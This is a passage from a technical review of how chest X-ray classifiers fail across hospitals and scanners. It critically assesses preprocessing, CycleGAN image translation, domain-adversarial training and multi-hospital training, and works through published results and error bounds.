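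new value = *x* + α*x*(1 − *x*)

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the network chooses an α between −1 and 1 for each round. With an α of 0.5, a pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.52, while black and white pixels stay the same. During training, a fixed disease classifier classifies the corrected images, and the network learns to choose α values that make those classifications more accurate. This requires labelled images from the new scanner, in this case 400 with pneumonia and 400 without.

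On chest radiographs from a second scanner, the correction raised the classifier's precision from 55% to 71% but lowered its recall from 97% to 73%. The test set had 100 images of sick patients and 100 of healthy ones, so the correction reduced the number of healthy patients flagged from about 78 to about 30, and the number of sick patients flagged from 97 to about 73. Accuracy rose from about 59% to 72%, close to the 75% on the original scanner.

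Much of this gain might come from lowering all the scores, and a higher cut-off would have the same effect without changing the images. The AUC would help to settle this, but Lu and colleagues report only precision and recall for pneumonia. For breast density on one type of mammography machine, they report AUCs of 0.52 for uncorrected images, 0.80 with the display settings stored for the images and 0.89 with the learned curve.

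### Adjusting contrast locally

Contrast limited adaptive histogram equalisation (CLAHE) can correct contrast that varies across an image. It uses histogram equalisation to compute a separate brightness curve for each small tile. It caps the count for each grey level in a tile's histogram, which limits how much it amplifies noise in nearly uniform tiles. It then blends the curves of neighbouring tiles to avoid visible edges.

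Swaraj and Verma tried CLAHE and ordinary histogram equalisation on three COVIDx images. They chose ordinary equalisation because CLAHE also brightened the bones, and they worried that a network might use the ribs to detect COVID-19. CLAHE may likewise make a faint marker or a scanner's grain easier to see.

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, measured the effect of CLAHE at an outside hospital. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on 51,627 CheXpert images. CLAHE did not help, with an average AUC of 0.742 without it and 0.738 with it. The internal AUC also barely changed.

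They tested whether the networks' features revealed patients' race, which, like the source of an image, affects many parts of the image. The AUC for race on CheXpert was 0.623 without CLAHE and 0.624 with it. They did not test whether CLAHE hides the source.

One reason for the lack of effect may be that Johnson and colleagues had already equalised the MIMIC-CXR images before release, leaving less for CLAHE to change. Sutariya and Petersen also used only one tile size and one contrast limit.

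### Normalising separate frequency bands

An image can be divided into frequency bands, which range from broad shapes, such as the outline of the chest, to fine details, such as edges and noise. Sharpening strengthens the fine bands more than the broad ones. Rescaling an image's contrast changes all bands by the same factor, so it can't undo sharpening.

The balance between the frequency bands seems to affect how well classifiers perform. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, trained networks on CheXpert and tested them on images from four collections. They grouped the test images by the balance of their frequencies and measured the AUC in each group. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and disease rate, sometimes almost twice as much. When they grouped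 the images by a measure that also depended on the overall strength of the frequencies, the AUC varied only slightly more than it did between random groups.

These groups may partly reflect which collection an image came from. But Halimi and colleagues also found clear differences between groups within single outside collections. They used frequencies only to find images on which a classifier does badly and did not try to correct them.

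Philipsen, Maduskar and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Computer-aided Detection of Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs Using Energy Normalization*, had tested a correction more than a decade earlier:

1. Divide the image into frequency bands.
2. Measure each band's energy, meaning its standard deviation, in the central part of the image.
3. Multiply the band by the average energy of that band in a set of training images, divided by its energy in this image.
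4. Add the bands together again.
5. Outline the lungs and the area between them, and repeat the correction using only that region.

For example, if a machine's sharpening has doubled the energy of the finest band from 3 to 6, step 3 multiplies that band by 3/6, halving it.

They tested a tuberculosis detection program on 200 images from each of three countries. The program had learned from images made with an Odelca machine, the type used in Zambia:

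| Test images | Machine | AUC without correction | AUC with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zambia | Odelca | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| The Gambia | Atomed, mobile | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| United Kingdom | Philips | 0.47 | 0.84 |

These gains are much larger than those of Zunaed and colleagues. They were also larger for the two machines that differed from the one used in training, as expected if the correction removes scanner differences. The gain in Zambia was not statistically significant. Every country supplied both normal and abnormal images, so the program could not have improved by recognising the country. But the program is old, and a modern network trained on many thousands of images may gain less.

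Normalising the bands can even out sharpening, blur and the overall strength of noise, but it can't change the pattern of the noise or remove a marker. It can also weaken small signs of disease that lie in the same band as the noise.

### Redrawing images in another scanner's style

Generative networks can change noise, texture and contrast together without anyone describing the differences first. In *Computer-aided abnormality detection in chest radiographs in a clinical setting via domain-adaptation*, Dubey, Young and colleagues (2020) trained CycleGAN to make MIMIC-CXR images look like ChestX-ray14 images. DeGrave and colleagues had used the same system to expose shortcuts.

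Their classifier, trained on ChestX-ray14, detected abnormal radiographs with an AUC of 0.98 on that dataset and 0.79 on MIMIC-CXR. The team selected 5,800 MIMIC-CXR images whose noise and texture were especially unlike those of ChestX-ray14. Redrawing these images raised the AUC on them from 0.73 to 0.75.

After redrawing, the noise and texture of the two collections overlapped almost completely by the team's own measure, but the AUC rose by only 0.02. It should have risen more if differences in noise and texture had caused most of the drop from 0.98. Different patients and labels probably explain part of the drop, but the redrawing may also have damaged signs of disease.

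Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, explain how redrawing images to match a target collection can damage them by erasing or adding disease. If disease is rarer in the target collection, the network that checks for redrawn images can use visible disease as a clue, so the network that redraws them can reduce its loss by erasing the disease. If disease is more common there, the redrawing network can reduce its loss by adding it.

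The pressure to erase disease could be strong, because the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH were 34.2% and 1.2%. Suppose a network redraws Mount Sinai images in the NIH style without changing the disease. In an equal mixture of redrawn and real NIH images, about 97% of the images with pneumonia would be redrawn. The checking network could easily use pneumonia to identify redrawn images, and the redrawing network could prevent this by removing signs of pneumonia from the lungs.

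CycleGAN's cycle loss doesn't reliably prevent the network from erasing a tumour, because the network can hide information about the tumour elsewhere in the image and use it to restore the tumour later.

Cohen and colleagues tested the effect on artificial brain scans. They trained CycleGAN to convert one type of MRI scan into another. Half of the original scans showed tumours, and the team varied the share of scans with tumours in the target set from 0% to 100%. They then ran a separate tumour classifier on 300 converted scans. It detected more tumours as that share rose, although the patients were the same each time. This classifier was only 80% accurate, but the converted scans also visibly gained and lost tumours.

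A brightness curve, such as the one Lu and colleagues use, can't add or erase a single tumour because it treats all pixels of the same value alike. Developers who need the stronger method can reduce the risk by training it on two sets with equal rates of every disease they know about. This is impossible in worst-case confounding.

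## Training features that do not reveal the hospital

CycleGAN trains networks against each other to make one hospital's images look like another's. Domain-adversarial training applies this adversarial approach to the classifier's features, the numbers it computes from an image and uses to make a diagnosis. Ideally, these features would contain signs of disease but no information that identifies the hospital.

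### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The method uses a feature extractor, which turns a radiograph into features, and two classifiers that read those features. The disease classifier predicts the diagnosis. The source classifier, also called the adversary, predicts which hospital the image came from. Training repeats these steps:

1. The extractor computes the features of a batch of images from several hospitals.
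2. Both classifiers make their predictions, and the program calculates a loss for each.
3. Each classifier adjusts its own weights to lower its own loss.
4. The extractor adjusts its weights to lower the disease loss and raise the source loss.

In 2015, Ganin and Lempitsky proposed a simple way to do all this in one pass. They placed a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the source classifier. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but during backpropagation it flips the sign of the gradient from the source classifier. Ordinary gradient descent then pushes the extractor away from features that reveal the source.

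Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, write the combined objective as

total loss = disease loss − λ × source loss

The extractor and the disease classifier minimise this total, while the source classifier maximises it, which it can do only by getting better at predicting the source.

The coefficient λ sets how much diagnostic performance the extractor can lose in order to hide the source hospital. For example, if slightly raising one of the extractor's weights increases the disease loss at a rate of 0.3 and the source loss at a rate of 0.5, then with λ = 1 the combined loss changes at a rate of 0.3 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.2. Gradient descent therefore raises the weight, even though this slightly increases the disease loss. With λ = 0.2, the rate is 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.2, so gradient descent lowers the weight. Setting λ to zero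 gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the combined loss may be lowest when the extractor gives every image the same features, which hide the hospital completely but are useless for diagnosis.

### A pneumonia score that does not depend on the view

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, used an adversary to hide the X-ray view instead of the hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 on frontal images from CheXpert and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The same program extracted both datasets' labels from radiology reports, so different definitions of pneumonia probably explain little of the performance gap between the datasets.

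They chose the view because its link with pneumonia can change between hospitals. Sicker patients usually get AP images, but in CheXpert the pneumonia rate was 3.9% on PA images and 2.1% on AP images. A network that learned to associate PA images with pneumonia would do worse at a hospital where pneumonia is more common on AP images. The shortcut was weak, since the reported counts imply that the view alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.54. Erasing text would not have removed the shortcut, because saliency maps showed clues to the view all over the image, including inside the lungs.

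Their adversary is trained to predict the view from a single number, the pneumonia score. The team trained the adversary on the whole training set, then updated the classifier once on a single batch, and repeated this cycle with λ = 1. This keeps the adversary close to its best, so the classifier can't succeed merely because the adversary is poorly trained.

They compared the result with three simpler corrections. One sampled images with weights that made pneumonia equally common in both views, and another deleted 77,117 AP images for the same purpose. The third gave the classifier the view as an extra input during training and replaced it with the average value in testing. These are the AUCs, averaged over three runs:

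| Method | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.008 |
| View as extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.078 |
| Deleting images | 0.684 | 0.689 | −0.005 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 | 0.037 |

The adversary almost closed the generalisation gap, but more than half of the reduction came from a lower internal score. The external gain of 0.036 is what matters to a new hospital. That gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs of the standard network, and it was measured on one outside collection.

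After adversarial training, a newly trained network could no longer predict the view from the pneumonia score better than chance. The classifier's features still separated AP from PA images, but along a direction almost unrelated to the disease direction, with a correlation of 0.008 compared with 0.197 in the standard network.

Janizek and colleagues also show how to decide whether a trait needs hiding, by testing whether the classifier's score reveals it. A network could tell patients' sex from CheXpert images with an AUC of 0.9997, but the standard classifier's pneumonia score did not reveal it. Men and women had almost the same pneumonia rate (2.39% and 2.42%), so training did not push the classifier to use sex. The test requires a record of the trait for each image, and hospitals often don't keep one for markers or processing settings.

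### Hiding the collection in COVID-19 images

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, used the gradient reversal described above to train features not to reveal the image's source. They call their method feature disentanglement, a broader term for separating signs of disease from other information in the features.

The team trained on COVIDx, which has images from five sources, to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They started from three existing networks and kept their weights fixed. A small added network compressed the features to 64 numbers, which were the input to the disease and source classifiers. The weight on hiding the source, λ, fell from 10 to 1 over 200 rounds of training, so diagnosis had relatively more weight later. After every round, the team trained the source classifier until it stopped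 improving, which made the results vary less between runs.

The outside test used 31,530 radiographs from hospitals in China. The AUCs below average the results for the three classes. For comparison, the team also tried masking everything but the lungs and equalising the histogram:

| Starting network | Standard | Masked and equalised | Adversarial | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on older chest radiographs | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
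| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-Net | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training raised the external AUC in five of six comparisons, by up to 0.13. The exception was COVID-Net with masked images, where the AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.62. Trivedi and colleagues think masking may also discard signs of disease. The best external AUC, 0.73, is far below the internal AUCs of 0.96 and 0.97 for standard training.

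A separate source classifier, trained afterwards, tested how much the features still revealed about the source. Its AUC, averaged over the five sources, was 0.93 to 0.97 for standard training on whole images, 0.80 to 0.88 with masking and equalisation, and 0.52 to 0.57 with the adversary.

### Newer tests with the hospital as the target

Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, tested whether hiding the hospital's identity in a network's features improves transfer between hospitals. They trained the network, without diagnoses, to give two altered versions of the same NIH or CheXpert radiograph similar features. In one variant, an adversary also tried to identify each image's hospital from its features. They then froze the features and trained a simple pneumonia classifier on NIH images only.

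| | Without adversary | With adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh classifier's accuracy at naming the hospital | 98.9% | 85.0% |
| Pneumonia AUC, RSNA images | 0.780 ± 0.020 | 0.724 ± 0.096 |
| Pneumonia AUC, CheXpert images | 0.731 ± 0.055 | 0.800 ± 0.040 |

The hospital remained easy to identify compared with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The AUC fell on one test set and rose on the other, but neither result is reliable. The CheXpert test had only eight images with pneumonia. The RSNA set is drawn from the NIH's own images, so it can't show how well the features work at an unseen hospital, although Bouaziz and Chebouba treat it as one. The spread between the three runs on RSNA images was almost five times as large with the adversary, which suggests that the method is unstable. The extractor was also trained without a disease loss, so nothing specifically discouraged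 it from discarding signs of pneumonia along with signs of the hospital.

An earlier paper, *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2020), tested classifiers on images in which the link between hospital and disease was reversed. In the two training sets, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia images came from the NIH and the rest from Guangzhou. In the test set, only 10% of the pneumonia images came from the NIH. Classifiers were right 52.7% of the time with standard training and 57.7% with domain-adversarial training, compared with about 50% for guessing.

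The adversary, however, was trained to distinguish the two training sets, and each was a mixture of images from the same two hospitals. Training the extractor to hide whether an image came from the 90% or the 80% mixture does little to make it hide the hospital. Age was a second shortcut, because the Guangzhou images show children.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared standard training with seven methods meant to work across hospitals, training on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and testing on PadChest. None of the seven used an adversary. The closest to adversarial training was CORAL, which makes the averages and correlations of the features match between hospitals. CORAL's AUC for pneumonia was 0.756, compared with 0.718 for standard training, but the standard result varied by 0.053 between runs. Over eight findings,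 CORAL's average AUC was 0.855, compared with 0.862 for standard training. None of the seven methods was consistently better than standard training on chest radiographs.

### What hiding the source can cost

These mixed results have a possible explanation in theory: if the source predicts the diagnosis, hiding the source also hides part of the diagnosis. In worst-case confounding, it hides all of it. Let *Z* be the features and suppose that every image from source A shows COVID-19 and no image from source B does. If *Z* is independent of the source, then for any value *z*,

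P(COVID-19 | *Z* = *z*) = P(source A | *Z* = *z*) = P(source A)

The first step holds because "COVID-19" and "source A" describe the same images. The second follows from the definition of independence. Every image therefore gets the same probability of disease, and the AUC is 0.5. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues ruled out hiding the source as a fix for their COVID-19 data.

The results of Trivedi and colleagues seem to contradict this, because COVIDx comes close to that case, but their external gains may come mostly from separating normal images from other pneumonia. The normal images in COVIDx and nearly all its images of other pneumonia come from the same source, so a network can learn to separate those two classes without knowing the source. The team does not report results for each class, but it does report that COVID-19 and other pneumonia became harder to tell apart in the features.

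Those features also can't have been fully independent of the source. With COVID-Net and whole images, the internal AUC after adversarial training averaged 0.92 over the three classes. The AUC for COVID-19 was therefore at least 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76, the value it would have if the other two were perfect. The large source supplied nearly all the images without COVID-19 and none with it, so the COVID-19 score alone must have separated that source from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.71. The separate source classifier averaged 0.53 over five sources, so either the average hides one source that was still recognisable or the classifier failed to detect source information in the features.

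Confounding is usually partial, as at Mount Sinai and the NIH, where 34.2% and 1.2% of images had the pneumonia label. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower limit on the errors in such cases. They measure how far apart two distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*. Its square root behaves like a distance, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the argument runs as follows:

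1. The predictions computed from those features also have the same distribution at both hospitals.
2. The distance between the two true disease rates is therefore at most the distance from truth to prediction at the first hospital plus the same distance at the second.
3. Each of those distances is at most the square root of the error rate at that hospital, so √*D* ≤ √(error 1) + √(error 2).
4. Squaring both sides, and using (*a* + *b*)² ≤ 2(*a*² + *b*²), gives error 1 + error 2 ≥ *D*/2.

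For two disease rates, *D* is the entropy of the average rate minus the average of the two entropies, where the entropy of a rate *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). The average of 34.2% and 1.2% is 17.7%, so

*D* = 0.6735 − (0.9267 + 0.0938)/2 = 0.163

The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.082. This limit uses base-2 logarithms, which fits Zhao and colleagues' statement that *D* ranges from 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, *D* could not exceed 0.693, and the limit would be 0.057.

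The true lower limit on the error sum is 0.33, much higher than 0.082. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) studied groups of people instead of hospitals and found that the errors must add up to at least the difference between the two rates, here 0.342 − 0.012. A classifier whose predictions don't depend on the hospital flags the same share *q* of patients at both. It must be wrong for at least |0.342 − *q*| of patients at Mount Sinai and at least |*q* − 0.012| at the NIH, which add up to at least 0.33 for any *q*. Calling every patient healthy gives an error sum of 0.342 + 0.012 = 0.354, so a classifier that fully hides the hospital can hardly improve on that by this measure.

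The limit applies to yes-or-no decisions and weights both hospitals equally. It does not limit the AUC within each hospital. A score such as a within-hospital percentile could rank patients perfectly at each hospital and still have the same distribution at both. The errors would come from applying one cut-off to both hospitals. The limit was small in the view experiment anyway, because pneumonia rates of 3.9% and 2.1% imply a minimum error sum of only 0.018.

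Equal disease rates don't guarantee success if the labels come from only one hospital. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, each image is a single number. At hospital A the numbers run from −1 to 0 and the upper half are sick. At hospital B they run from 1 to 2 and the lower half are sick. A rule that calls every number between −0.5 and 1.5 sick is always right. An extractor can hide the hospital by adding 1 to A's numbers and subtracting 1 from B's, so that both run from 0 to 1. Now the upper half are sick at A and the lower half at B, so any rule that classifies a number correctly for one hospital misclassifies it for the other. A developer with labels only from A would see a perfect score there, while the classifier would be wrong about every patient at B.

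In experiments with images of digits, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly at first and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. Stopping training early might help, but a developer without labels from the new hospital would not know when to stop.

### Matching within each diagnosis, or balancing first

A weaker requirement is that features look the same at every hospital among sick patients, and also among healthy patients, though the overall mix may differ. A developer can do this by training one source classifier on images with the disease and another on images without it. A perfect pneumonia classifier would meet this requirement, even though it would flag 34.2% of patients at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH.

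*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) argues for matching features between domains (here, hospitals) separately for each diagnosis. It calls the ordinary approach, which matches features across all diagnoses together, "fundamentally flawed" when disease rates differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar case for matching between groups of people, with the goal of equal true positive and false positive rates.

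Matching features within each diagnosis does not help when all the COVID-19 images come from one source and all the healthy images come from another. The source classifier for each diagnosis then sees only one source, so it provides no training signal to stop the extractor from using the shortcut. The approach also assumes that the label means the same thing everywhere. Mount Sinai's pneumonia label was looser than the NIH's, so forcing its patients' features to match those of NIH patients could obscure real differences.

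The other option is to balance disease rates across hospitals before training the adversary, which reduces the minimum error sum to zero. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) does this for microscope slides of tissue, using a collection balanced by both disease and hospital. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026) artificially alters chest radiographs and trains the adversary to recognise the alteration rather than the hospital. If sick and healthy images get each alteration equally often, hiding it from the adversary removes no diagnostic information. But the network learns to ignore only those alterations, which may not resemble the differences between real hospitals.

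Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, tested both balancing and an adversary on CheXpert. The disease was fluid around the lungs, and the trait to hide was the patient's sex. They selected training images so that sex predicted the disease 95% of the time, then tested on images where the link was reversed and on images with no link. They also tried two methods that split the features into one part for the disease and one for sex, and penalise dependence between the parts. One method uses another network to estimate the mutual information between the parts. The other uses distance correlation, which compares the distances between images in one part with the distances between the same images in the other.

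| Method | AUC, link reversed | AUC, no link | Accuracy of reading sex from the disease features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.458 | 0.805 | 76.5% |
| Distance correlation | 0.534 | 0.830 | 75.7% |
| Adversary | 0.674 | 0.849 | 67.6% |
| Balancing | 0.798 | 0.900 | 64.0% |
| Mutual information | 0.877 | 0.924 | 56.4% |

The adversary helped, but repeating images from the rare combinations until the groups were balanced helped more and is much simpler. The mutual information method worked best but took longer to train. Müller and Berens later tested combinations of methods on the same task and two others, and their best models used balancing together with one of the methods for separating the features.

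Yet in the view experiment by Janizek and colleagues, both forms of balancing did worse than standard training. The strength of the shortcut may explain the difference. Balancing removes a serious problem when sex predicts the disease 95% of the time, but there is little to remove when the view alone gives an AUC of 0.54, and discarding or repeating images may then do more harm than good. These results also may not apply to hiding the hospital, because sex is a single trait with a reliable label, while hospitals differ in many ways at once.

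### Checking with a fresh source classifier

The features may still reveal the hospital even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance during training, because that result shows only that one particular classifier failed. The adversary is often small, and the extractor changes after every batch, so the features can start to encode the hospital in a form the adversary hasn't yet learned to detect.

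The remedy is to freeze the extractor after training and train a new source classifier from scratch on its features. With this test, Bouaziz and Chebouba could still identify the hospital 85% of the time, and Müller and colleagues could identify the patient's sex in 67.6% of cases. Both teams used simple classifiers, so a stronger one might recover more, as one did for patients' sex in the study by Kim and colleagues.

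A fresh classifier can also identify the hospital better than chance when the features contain nothing but a correct diagnosis, if the disease is more common at one hospital than the other. On an equal mixture of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, it could guess "Mount Sinai" for every patient with pneumonia and "NIH" for everyone else. It would be right for the 34.2% of Mount Sinai images with pneumonia and the 98.8% of NIH images without it, which averages to 66.5%. To find out whether the features reveal more than the diagnosis, the developer has to run the check separately on patients with and without the disease. Pneumonia can't explain the 85% in the test by Bouaziz and Chebouba, because it was rare at both hospitals, at 0.9% of the NIH training images and 2.4% of those from CheXpert.

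## Training on many hospitals and testing at new ones

Developers can train a classifier on images from many hospitals instead of training it to ignore the hospital. This weakens hospital shortcuts most when every hospital supplies sick and healthy patients in the same proportions. In practice, disease rates differ between hospitals, and a network can learn each hospital's rate along with the look of its images.

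### Disease rates in pooled training data

Compton and colleagues report how common each disease is in the four large public collections. For the collections with the highest and lowest pneumonia rates, the approximate counts are:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | 16,600 | 226,400 | 6.82% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 1,500 | 111,500 | 1.31% |

Both collections contain both classes, whereas in worst-case confounding two of the four combinations of collection and class would be empty. Predicting the class from the collection alone gives an AUC of (1 + 0.918 − 0.670)/2 = 0.62.

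Adding more hospitals doesn't necessarily weaken the shortcut further. With CheXpert (2.43%) and PadChest (4.84%) added, the source-only AUC rises to 0.65, because more pairs of patients now come from different hospitals. The shortcut's strength depends less on the number of hospitals than on how much their disease rates differ.

A network that recognises the source can use its disease rate as a starting point:

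odds of pneumonia = odds at that source × strength of the evidence in the image

Suppose a cloudy patch is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. In MIMIC-CXR the starting odds of pneumonia are 0.0682/0.9318, or 0.073. The patch raises them to 0.73, a probability of 42%. In ChestX-ray14 the same patch gives a probability of 12%. Each probability is right for its own hospital, so training reinforces both. At a new hospital neither collection's starting odds are right, but the network may still use those of whichever collection the image resembles.

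Compton and colleagues examined the 47 settings in which adding a second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy. In 37 of them, accuracy rose for sick patients from the hospital with the higher disease rate and healthy patients from the other, whose diagnoses could be predicted from the hospital alone. It fell for everyone else. Learning more about the disease should not make a network less accurate for any group, so the pattern suggests that the networks were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

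For most diseases, the lower the added hospital's disease rate was relative to the original hospital's, the more harm adding it did. Pneumonia detection often got worse, while detection of an enlarged heart almost always improved, perhaps because an enlarged heart is easier to see. Adding a hospital did harm in 43% of settings, but in 51% when the team kept the number of training images constant, so part of the benefit of a second hospital comes from having more images.

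These tests used images from the same two hospitals, so they don't show how the classifiers perform at other hospitals. In *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021) trained on two of the four collections, used a third to choose the best version of the network, and tested on the fourth. Drawing images from both training collections at every step, instead of at random from the combined pool, raised the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.86.

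It isn't clear why this helped. The two training collections were already the same size, so a random batch of 64 images would usually contain between 24 and 40 from each. Using equal numbers of images from each collection also doesn't make their disease rates equal.

Neither team tested whether training on more hospitals improves performance at a new one when the number of training images stays the same. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the network trained on images from two hospitals did best at Indiana, but it also had the most training images.

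### A COVID-19 tool in live use at 12 hospitals

*A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a COVID-19 classifier from development into live use at M Health Fairview, a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota. The main training set had 2,220 radiographs of patients with COVID-19 and 36,288 others, all from those hospitals.

Both classes came from the same hospital group, so a classifier could not use the source to predict the diagnosis, as it could with the mixed collections of 2020. But the negative images ended on 3 March 2020 and the positive ones began on 2 March, so any change in equipment or routine during the pandemic would still separate the classes. The team also added 9,592 public images, in which the positives and negatives did come from different collections.

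The tool processed each radiograph in four steps:

1. **Search for unusual images.** A network that had learned to tell real training images from generated ones scored the radiograph twice, once as a supposed positive and once as a supposed negative. If both scores were below 0.1, the tool set the image aside for a person to check.
2. **Lung segmentation.** A U-Net outlined the lungs.
3. **Check of the outline.** The tool rejected the image if the lungs filled less than 10% or more than 90% of it.
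4. **Classification.** A DenseNet-121 returned a score for COVID-19. In training, its loss was the average loss over positive images or over negative ones, whichever was larger, so it couldn't do well by neglecting the rarer class.

The two checks rejected about 10% of images, including a side view filed as a frontal one. Removing such images probably makes the remaining scores more reliable. But step 1 measures how much an image resembles the training set, so it might reject many more images from a hospital with unfamiliar machines.

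Sun and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Images | With COVID-19 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public collections | Not reported | Not reported | above 0.95 |
| M Health Fairview, July 2020 | 7,005 | 1,777 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | 10,002 | 3,001 | 0.76 |
| Emory University, Georgia | 2,002 | 1,001 | 0.72 |
| Live use, first week | 683 | 139 | 0.70 |
| Live use, weeks 8–19 | 5,335 | 258 | 0.70 |

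The team calls the score on public collections unrealistic. Lung segmentation did not prevent this, which fits Dack and Dai's finding that the heart and lungs alone reveal the source. At Indiana, the negative images were from 2019 and the positives from 2020, so the difference in dates may have raised the score there too. At Emory, both classes came from the same five months, and the AUC was lower.

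The tool performed worse in live use than at either outside university, although the 12 live hospitals belonged to the group that had supplied the training images. The most likely reason is that the patients differed. The July test covered all adults, while the live tool excluded patients with a confirmed infection and ran only for those who had tested negative or whose COVID-19 status was unknown. Patients who later needed intensive care had a median score of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for milder cases and 0.0 for patients without the disease, so the tool was weakest on mild cases. Over the 11 weeks from January to March 2021, the AUC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 without a clear trend.

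The precision of 0.97 reported in live use is probably the share of negative results that were correct. It rose from 0.95 to 0.98 as the share of patients with COVID-19 fell from 7.1% to 3.5%, whereas the share of alarms that are correct normally falls as a disease gets rarer. About 95% of negative results would have been correct by chance, so 0.97 is much less impressive than it looks.

### Four collections tested against one another

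Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of the four large collections and tested them on all four. These are the AUCs averaged over the seven designs, with the training collection on the left and the test collection at the top:

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CheXpert** | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| **MIMIC-CXR** | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
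| **ChestX-ray14** | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| **PadChest** | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The average was 0.88 for the four internal tests and 0.63 for the twelve external ones, a generalisation gap of 0.25. F1 scores fell further. For ResNet50, one of the seven designs, they were between 0.76 and 0.88 internally and mostly between 0.3 and 0.4 externally.

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of training and test collections matters more than the design of the network, but their own results partly contradict this. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, one had an AUC of 0.860 and another 0.485. Both had the same training images, labels and test patients, so differences in labelling or patients can't explain why only one transferred. They must have learned different features, which is consistent with one of them relying on a shortcut.

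Their source classifier recognised at least 99.9% of the images from every collection except CheXpert, where it recognised 89.7%. Yet CheXpert was the hardest collection to transfer to, and PadChest was the easiest. How easily a network can recognise a hospital's images doesn't seem to predict how well a diagnostic network will do there.

The team also tested one design, DenseNet-161, on different age groups within each collection that records age. The percentages show each group's share of the images:

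| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | 0.597 (19%) | 0.883 (49%) | 0.746 (32%) |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.851 (32%) | 0.938 (56%) | 0.612 (12%) |
| PadChest | 0.682 (6%) | 0.966 (31%) | 0.824 (63%) |

Rafferty and Rajan attribute the low scores to some groups being rare in the training data. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because patients aged 65 and over make up most of PadChest and still had a lower AUC than middle-aged patients. The AUC was also higher for men than for women in all three collections, including PadChest, where women are a slight majority. A hospital with many young patients could get a much lower AUC than the internal test suggests, even with identical machines.

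### An earlier argument that the labels change

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, ran a similar comparison and blamed poor generalisation on the labels more than the images. They trained networks on single collections, on all of them, and on all except the one used for testing. The network trained on all of them did best in almost every test. They attribute this to its training on images from the same source as the test images, rather than to better generalisation.

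Classifiers trained on some collections and tested on others detected an enlarged heart, oedema and fluid around the lungs well. They did worst on infiltration, a vague term for cloudy areas. Cohen and colleagues argue that if only the images differed between hospitals, performance should drop for every finding. Because performance was good for more than half of the findings and varied widely for the rest, they suspect that radiologists and labelling programs give different labels to similar images.

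The argument is weaker than it sounds because shortcuts also affect some findings more than others, as the contrast between pneumonia and an enlarged heart shows. The direct check of the labels is more convincing. Other researchers had relabelled some of the ChestX-ray14 images, and the original pneumonia labels matched the new ones with an F1 as low as 0.10.

Cohen and colleagues also trained one network with a separate output for each finding in each collection, and pushed the outputs for the same finding to become similar. The outputs for masses, nodules, fibrosis and a few other findings remained different. This may be because labels such as "nodule" meant different things at different hospitals, or because the different outputs compensated for differences between scanners.

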